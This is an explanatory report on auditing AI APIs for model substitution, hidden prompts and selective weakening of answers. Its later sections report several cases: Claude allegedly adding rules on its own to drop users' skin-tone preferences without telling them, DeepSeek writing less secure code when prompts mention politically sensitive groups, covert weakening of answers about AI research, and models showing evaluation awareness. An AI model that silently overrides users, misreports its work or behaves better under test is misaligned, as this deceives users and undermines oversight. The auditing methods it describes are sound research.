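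5. Run the same procedure on the local copy under 16 to 19 honest configurations, and find the count that each exceeds in only 5% of audits. Flag the endpoint if its count is higher than the largest of these.

In the main tests, that limit was between five and eight answers out of 200. The researchers tried the method on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest after reading the documentation and running a short check. None had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%.

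Mei and colleagues then simulated a provider that diverted 10% of requests to another model. Across 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and type of request, the median detection rate was 99%. An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took a few minutes on one graphics processor. When they calibrated the two older tests against the same honest configurations, neither test detected any of the 10% substitutions they tried.

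The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. For one provider's version, the detection rate was 33% with short answers and 69% with long ones. For long answers from the developer's own platform, the rate never exceeded 7%, even when a quarter of requests went to the older model.

The auditor's list of honest configurations determines what counts as cheating. When the list omitted repetition penalties, the test falsely flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of short-answer audits. The list also included versions with compressed weights, so a provider that quietly served one might pass, and a customer who had paid for full precision could reasonably object. But the test flagged an endpoint that openly added its own system prompt in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer audits.

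### Comparing which tools a model picks

Many models now act as agents that use software tools, such as a calendar or an email program. Wang, Zhao and colleagues identify a model from the tools it chooses. They wrote 20 tasks, each with several equally suitable tools, and gave each task to the model 50 times with the tools in random order. The test adds up the squared differences between the endpoint's choices and the trusted copy's, then compares the total with the totals produced when the labels showing which of the two made each choice are shuffled. An audit takes 1,000 requests and costs well under a dollar.

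The test distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models, as did the older tests, and raised no false alarms when the researchers compared each model with itself. The advantage of tool choices is that system prompts seldom affect them. Wang and colleagues tested five models with three hidden system prompts, the shortest a single space, without changing the models' weights. Their test wrongly reported a different model in one of the 15 cases (7%), compared with ten for model equality testing (67%) and eight for the rank test (53%). These rates are imprecise because there were so few cases, but the gap is large.

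The test is much weaker against partial substitution. When the researchers mixed answers from GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, the test no longer detected the substitute once half the answers were genuine. With a newer pair of models, it failed once 40% were genuine. A provider that diverted one request in ten would probably pass, although API-TAIL might catch it if the model's weights were public. The test also ignores system prompts, so it can miss cases where the system prompt made the answers worse.

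Auditors can detect some hidden prompts with a simpler check, comparing token counts. APIs usually report how many tokens a request contained, and a count consistently higher than the auditor's own suggests that the provider added text. Wang and colleagues found that 44% of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter departed from the model's official format, in some cases because the provider had added a system prompt.

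### What is left for closed models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models secret, which rules out several of these tests.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Requests per check | Use on a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | A trusted source of answers | 100–250 | Resellers only |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The weights, in practice | 100 | No |
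| API-TAIL | The weights | 200 | No |
| AgentProv | A trusted source of tool choices | 1,000 | Resellers only |
| Log probability tracking | Token probabilities | About 10 | Yes, if the API returns them |
| Border inputs | A visible first token and near-ties | 15 | Yes, on many endpoints |

An auditor can check a reseller's models against the developer's official API, treating the API as the trusted copy. Wang and colleagues compared nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the official versions, and all nine matched. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a way to estimate what fraction of requests a reseller diverts to a different model, using only the returned text.

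Nobody outside the company has a trusted copy of the model to check the official API against. An auditor can only compare new measurements of the API with earlier ones, which reveals changes made after the first measurement. If the company was already serving a weaker model than it advertised, later measurements would match the first and the test would not detect the substitution.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and changes are also harder to detect when a service hides that reasoning. For these models, the border-input method relies on the first word of the reasoning, and it failed on two endpoints that concealed it. Some companies show a summary of the reasoning instead, and *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to detect substitution from those summaries alone.

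An auditor may also care more about whether a model's behaviour changed than whether the model itself did. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures changes in behaviour by repeating the same tests on an unchanged model, to establish the random variation in results, and then on models altered by known amounts. The researchers trained models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. One resulting change was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, so a single overall score would have missed it.

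### The faults behind worse answers from Claude in 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. One explanation for such a decline is throttling, in which a company saves computing power by serving a weaker model at busy times. Anthropic confirmed the decline but denied that explanation, saying that it never reduced quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load". It blamed three overlapping faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes:

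- A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window, meaning the amount of text a model can handle at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4.
- Wrong settings on one type of chip corrupted the choice of tokens. This affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

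According to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), the routing error began on 5 August and at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. At that rate, 200 independent requests would include one or two faulty ones, too few for most tests to detect. But the routing was also "sticky", so the same users kept reaching the wrong servers while others had no trouble. An auditor with a single account could have met the fault repeatedly or not at all. The auditor would have needed many accounts, because further requests from the same account would have tended to reach the same servers.

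Sticky routing also creates clusters of affected users, as on Twitter, without anyone having targeted them. The fault could easily have felt like throttling to those users. But throttling should make answers worse at busy hours than at quiet ones, whereas these faults began on particular dates and ended with repairs.

Anthropic's account is detailed and gives dates that users could compare with their own saved answers. But outsiders could not see which server had handled a request, so they had to take the company's word for the cause. The users were right about the decline, and in *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report that Anthropic updated during its investigation, the company thanked them for helping it find the bugs.

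### Claude Code in 2026

Similar complaints arose in March and April 2026 about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays | 7 April |
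| 26 March | A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 10 April |
| 16 April | A new system prompt told the model to keep its text short | 20 April |

Anthropic says that none of this affected the API. Tests run through the API would therefore have found nothing wrong, even though the complaints were justified. An auditor has to test the product people are complaining about.

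Anthropic repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is hard to reconcile with the first change, which it made deliberately after its own tests had shown "slightly lower intelligence" at medium effort. It did tell users about the change in the app, and they could switch back, though most kept the new default.

The system prompt shows how small a harmful change can be. Weeks of internal testing found no problem, but a broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on one evaluation. If that means the model went from completing 70% of tasks to 67%, then by the formula used earlier for pairs of twins, a customer would need to run about 3,700 tasks before the change and 3,700 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Using the same tasks both times would reduce that number, but few customers could run a test even half that size.

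Claude Code also passes some work to Haiku, a cheaper model. Users quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) said it did so more often than they expected and that they could see this only in the detailed logs. Anthropic's report did not address this. An app can therefore send work to a cheaper model even when each endpoint serves the model it is named for.

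One user, Stella Laurenzo, measured the decline using 6,852 saved sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. Claude had become more likely to edit code without first reading the surrounding files, and its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ judged that these symptoms closely matched the causes Anthropic found. The sessions came from only four projects, so the evidence is narrower than the totals suggest.

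Laurenzo linked the decline to an update that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that the update changed only what the screen showed, not how the model reasoned. If he was right, the update was a confounder that arrived at about the same time as the real causes.

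## Detecting answers withheld or weakened for particular topics or users

An AI service can pass every test that checks whether its model has been substituted and still give worse answers on one topic or to one group of customers. Those tests mostly send single letters or everyday requests, which would rarely touch the topic. To find selective weakening, an auditor has to start from a specific suspicion and compare requests that differ only in the suspected trigger.

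### Paired prompts

The method adapts the résumé experiments from which auditing took its name:

1. Write a set of tasks whose answers a grader can judge, such as programming problems.
2. Make two versions of each task that differ in one detail. One might ask for a login page for a Norwegian cultural centre, and the other for a Tibetan one.
3. Send both versions many times in random order, and start a new conversation each time so that earlier messages can't affect the answer.
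4. Delete the changed detail from the answers and shuffle them before graders see them.
5. Compare the failure rates of the two versions.

Blind grading matters because a grader who expects sabotage will look harder for errors in the code for the Tibetan centre. The detail changed between prompts must also leave the task equally difficult. Code for training a language model is harder to write than code for sorting a list, so a higher error rate on the training code would not by itself show sabotage.

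If the two versions fail at rates p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed for each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a difference between failure rates of 20% and 25% takes about 1,090 answers per version, while detecting one between 20% and 40% takes about 80. These sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. The calculation assumes independent answers, so writing more tasks is better than repeating a few.

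The auditor tests whether a service treats some people worse by sending the same prompts from accounts that differ in one respect, such as country or subscription type. The unit of analysis is then the account, not the answer.

### DeepSeek's code for politically sensitive customers

In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike applied this design to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 configurations of trigger words and ran each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 tests. They scored the resulting code from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

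The additions were unrelated to the programming. Some described an ordinary customer, such as a financial institution, and others described a customer the Chinese government would object to, such as one "run by Uyghurs". Without any addition, 19% of DeepSeek's answers contained vulnerabilities, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to the security-policy site Lawfare.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that DeepSeek wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In the largest increase it highlights, the rate of insecure code rose from a baseline of 19% to 27% or 28%, a relative increase of almost 50%.

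Each configuration had 250 answers, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to about 30%, so the test was a little too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it found. With roughly 120 additions to compare, about six would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance even if none had an effect. But three subjects that China is known to censor would be unlikely to pass by chance alone, unless most of the additions concerned such subjects.

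Refusals complicate the comparison of code quality. heise online's *DeepSeek-R1 Generates Insecure Code with Politically Sensitive Terms* reports that the model refused to write any code in 45% of the cases involving Falun Gong. At that rate, only about 138 of 250 prompts would produce code to grade, and those tasks might be easier or harder than the ones the model refused. An auditor should report the refusal rate separately and compare code quality only on tasks the model completed in both versions of the prompt.

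The ordinary customers served as a placebo comparison, which rules out the possibility that extra words alone make the code worse. Mentioning any small religious or ethnic group might still have that effect, perhaps because the model has learned from amateur websites that such groups tend to have badly written software. Adding Quakers or the Sámi to the list would test this.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes CrowdStrike as suggesting that training the model to follow Communist Party values had an unintended side effect on the code it wrote. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow matter worsens its behaviour in other areas. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it measured only the code.

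### Separating training from added filters

A company can make a model avoid a topic by training it to, or by adding a filter, an instruction or a router outside the model. If the weights are public, an auditor can find out which method the company used by sending the same pairs of prompts to a downloaded copy and to the company's hosted version.

| Downloaded copy, sensitive version of the task | Hosted version, sensitive version of the task | Likely cause |
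|---|---|---|
| Normal | Worse | Something the company added around the model |
| Worse | Worse by the same amount | Training |
| Worse | Worse by a larger amount | Both |
| Worse | Normal | The company hosts a different or corrected model |

"Worse" here means worse than the same system does on the neutral version of the same task. Suppose the downloaded copy fails 19% of neutral tasks and 28% of sensitive ones, and the hosted version fails 24% and 33%. The hosted version does worse on both kinds of task, perhaps because its weights are compressed, but the failure rate is nine points higher on sensitive tasks in both versions. The company has therefore added nothing specific to the topic.

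VentureBeat attributes the insecure code to DeepSeek's weights and not to external filters, so a business that runs its own copy would still have the problem. DeepSeek's app had a filter as well. In early 2025, users saw the app begin an answer about the Tiananmen Square massacre and then erase it. A language model only adds text, so a separate program must have erased the answer.

Auditors have no copy of a closed model to compare. In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had chosen OpenAI's GPT-4o noticed that the tone of replies to emotional messages had changed. OpenAI had said earlier that month that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that the app was switching models message by message, and said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. An auditor who averaged results over all messages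 could easily have missed the switching. It would have been much better to compare replies to pairs of messages that asked for the same help, with only one mentioning distress.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the passage that caused an outcry. If someone asked for help with developing leading language models, for instance with the systems used to train them, Anthropic would make the answer less effective, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The passage lists three methods:

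- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

Fable 5 openly routed requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) described the hidden safeguard as working the same way, but according to the original passage, Fable 5 would not fall back to another model under that safeguard. A test for a second model's style might therefore have missed it.

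Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. An auditor who sent 10,000 typical requests would expect to trigger them about three times. But if 0.1% of organisations accounted for all the affected requests and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would weaken the answers to 30% of their requests.

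Suppose that 20% of ordinary answers and 60% of weakened answers are bad. Across all customers, fewer than one bad answer in 1,000 would be due to the safeguards. At an organisation with 30% of its requests weakened, 32% of answers would be bad, and the safeguards would account for about three in eight of the bad answers there. Most customers would almost certainly have been wrong to blame the safeguards for a bad answer, but the few Anthropic had in mind would have been right fairly often.

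*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes objections to the limits from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Within two days, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible. According to the revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the apps now send a flagged request to the latest Opus model and notify the user. The API blocks the request by default and returns a reason.

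The system card also confirms that the first version changed the model's capabilities while it was running. Early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning, which users might well have noticed. Anthropic says the launched version, unlike the prototypes, did not increase the model's apparent distress, but the revised card does not report how much worse the answers became.

Other figures in the card suggest how hard selective weakening is to measure without notices. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to trusted partners with some safeguards removed. On a benchmark of 89 programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, even though 20.9% of Fable's runs met a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Each model ran each task five times, for 445 runs per model, which is too few for a simple comparison of the two scores to rule out chance.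 An 80% chance of detecting the gap would require about 1,360 runs per model. Comparing the models task by task would reduce that number, but few outsiders had access to Mythos 5.

### Silent weakening or open refusal

Anthropic gave its reasons for secrecy in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). It said visible safeguards "can be probed", so they have to be robust, which takes time. As with spam filters, a notice that a request was blocked lets an attacker keep rewording it until something gets through. A filter that can withstand this has to block a wider range of requests, including more innocent ones. Anthropic said a hidden filter could be narrower, with "very few false positives", and quicker to release.

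There is some evidence of how often visible filters affect users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, so fewer than 5% did. That figure can't be compared directly with 0.03% of traffic, because one session can contain many requests, but the visible filters clearly affected more people.

The system card also explains that Anthropic limited this kind of help because it feared speeding up other developers whose models would pose similar risks without similar safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a contractual ban does little to stop a developer willing to break it.

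The main objection to secretly weakening answers is that it can mislead the people who receive them. A user who is refused can use another model or do the work by hand, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it, and could spend weeks on a promising idea that fails only because the code was poor. A researcher whom the filter flags by mistake also won't know to complain, so the company loses the reports it needs to correct the filter.

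Critics also pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected that the company would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

Secrecy may not even work against the developers Anthropic worried about most. A large laboratory, unlike a student, can afford to run thousands of paired prompts and learn which wordings lead to worse answers. This would be harder if it had never seen Fable's full-strength answers on the subject, but it could compare the answers to requests that disguised their purpose with the answers to requests that stated it.

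The argument for secrecy is weaker here than for spam, because a weakened answer can put errors into somebody's work, while a hidden spam penalty leaves a post unread. Open refusal seems the better policy even if it blocks more people by mistake. Nathan Lambert, who was among the sharpest critics, accepted in Interconnects that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, even though they were frustrating.

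A company can also limit a model for everyone and announce it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it acknowledged that it had restricted some of the model's capabilities (Boero, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 et Mythos 5.2 lancés en même temps par Anthropic*). Customers could then decide whether to use a different model for work the restrictions affected.

### Claude and the dating app

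Later that month, users accused Claude of sabotage again. Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*, traces the dispute to a post by Pietro Schirano, a former Anthropic contractor, who said that Claude models tried to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage". Jake Kozloski, head of the dating service Keeper, then wrote that Claude had "silently added rules" to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had intentionally sabotaged a model for estimating IQ.

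Faisal (2026) gives the most detailed account of Keeper's evidence in *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences*. Keeper had Google's Gemini 4 Neon review the code, and it found rules that treated skin tone as a protected field. Kozloski also published a small test in which the program discarded a member's whole entry, including the eye colour, when the member marked light skin and blue eyes as "very important". Keeper estimated that the program had discarded the preferences of about 6.5% of members who had written any about looks. Evidence for the IQ allegation was still being gathered.

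All of this comes from the accuser, but the test is good evidence of what the code did, because a program either keeps an entry or drops it. Kozloski also posted logs in which Claude appears to agree to the feature, remove it, and fail to report the removal. If the logs are accurate, Keeper had a legitimate complaint, whatever one thinks of matching people by skin colour, because Claude could have refused openly.

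The logs don't show that Anthropic intended this. Its spokesman Edwin Wee Arbus wrote that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work". He attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too firmly to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. He said users could ask it to review and remove those rules. He also said some critics were circulating screenshots of the outdated system card from June.

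Some of the accusers treated Claude's own admissions as proof. 凤凰网's *Anthropic否认Claude受过破坏工作训练* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, quotes the software entrepreneur Drew Breunig's reply that asking a model proves nothing, because models almost always apologise, even when they made the right choice. An auditor could easily check this by accusing Claude of sabotage after sessions in which its work was correct and counting how often it confesses. If it confesses as often as in the sessions where users alleged sabotage, the confessions are worthless as evidence. Keeper's use of Gemini needs a similar control, since a model asked to look for sabotage may report it in anyone's code.

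An auditor could investigate the dispute further with paired prompts, asking Claude to build the same preference filter for skin tone, eye colour and height, a hundred times each in new projects, and counting how often it silently dropped the field. If it dropped only skin tone, the topic would be the trigger, but the cause could still be either overcaution, as Anthropic says, or a prohibition learned in training. Varying the length of the task could help distinguish them. Overcaution should be rare in short tasks, more common in longer ones, and disappear once the user tells Claude to remove its rules, while a trained prohibition should appear in short tasks too.

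Testing Schirano's broader claim requires a different pair of prompts. Arbus told him that Anthropic did not "degrade answers about AI research at serving time", but had limited some of Fable 5.2's skills during training, such as writing kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on chips. An auditor could ask for the same kernel twice, once for a language model and once for a weather simulation. If training had weakened the skill, the code should be equally poor both times. Code that was worse only when the prompt mentioned a language model would cast doubt on Arbus's statement.

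Arbus also said the behaviour was not specific to machine-learning research, and mentioned models, including Opus 5, that had not undergone these training changes. Running the same pairs on those models would show whether the changes made a difference.

### When the provider recognises the auditor

All these tests assume that the auditor gets the same service as everyone else. A provider that recognises an audit can send those requests to the full-strength model and keep the weaker one for ordinary customers. Zhu and colleagues include this in their definition of a dishonest provider, where the chance that a request goes to the substitute may depend on the prompt and on what the customer has sent before.

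Audits are often easy to recognise. They tend to use published benchmark questions, odd strings of characters or the same prompt hundreds of times, and they often come from a new account. Many providers store recently processed prompts to save computing power, and could also use them to spot repeats. Paired prompts are especially conspicuous because they are nearly identical.

If the provider recognises a fraction a of the auditor's requests and answers those properly, the measured gap shrinks to

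(1 − a) × true gap.

If a provider spots a share a of the auditor's requests and answers those normally, the auditor needs about 1/(1 − a)² times as many answers to detect suppression. For example, spotting half the requests shrinks a five-point gap to two and a half points, so the auditor needs roughly four times as many answers to find it. If the provider spots every request, the auditor can't detect the gap with any number of answers.

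The model itself can also recognise a test. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which the model did not always express in its written reasoning. Auditing a model that behaves better under test would give misleading results even if the provider treated every customer alike.

Ordinary-looking requests reduce both risks. The auditor can take prompts from real conversations and use each one only once, as Zhu and colleagues do. For a paired test, the auditor would write several hundred different tasks, toss a coin to decide which version of each to send, and spread them over many established accounts and several weeks. No account then sends both versions of a task, but the test needs more tasks because comparing answers to different tasks is less precise.

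Real users' logs are better still, because the provider gave those answers before anyone planned an audit. Logs alone are hard to interpret, since people who ask about sensitive topics may also ask harder questions. But an auditor can use them to test directly whether the provider recognizes the audit account. Volunteers save a day's prompts and answers, and the auditor sends the same prompts from the audit account that evening with the same settings. Graders then compare the two sets of answers without knowing which is which. If the audit account consistently gets better answers, the provider may be giving it special treatment, although the auditor should first check that no stored memories or personal instructions in the volunteers' accounts could explain the difference.

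### Missing from AI-generated search answers

Hidden suppression can also affect people who never use the AI service. Search engines increasingly answer questions with a written summary, and a website left out of the summary may lose its readers. In the legal article *Great Disappearance Acts*, Friedmann (2026) treats this as a counterpart to shadowbanning, but notes that it seems unintentional, at least at first sight. He cites a finding that ten major technology publications lost between 30% and 90% of their traffic from Google.

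People who have read a search engine's summary have less reason to click on any link, so every website loses readers. Those losses are therefore not evidence that anyone singled out these sites. An auditor has to compare a site with others to show that the engine omits that site in particular.

AI search engines typically retrieve documents whose meaning resembles the question, discard the less relevant ones, and have a model write an answer from the rest. A site can drop out at any of these stages, or the answer can use its material without a link. To measure these missing citations, an auditor can choose questions for which the site ranks well in ordinary search, ask each one repeatedly, and compare how often the answers cite that site and several similar sites.

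Each question must be asked repeatedly because the answers vary. If an engine normally cites a site in 20% of its answers to a question, the site will be missing from ten answers in a row about 11% of the time. The site's owner should also check whether the site's settings block the search company's crawler, the program that collects pages.
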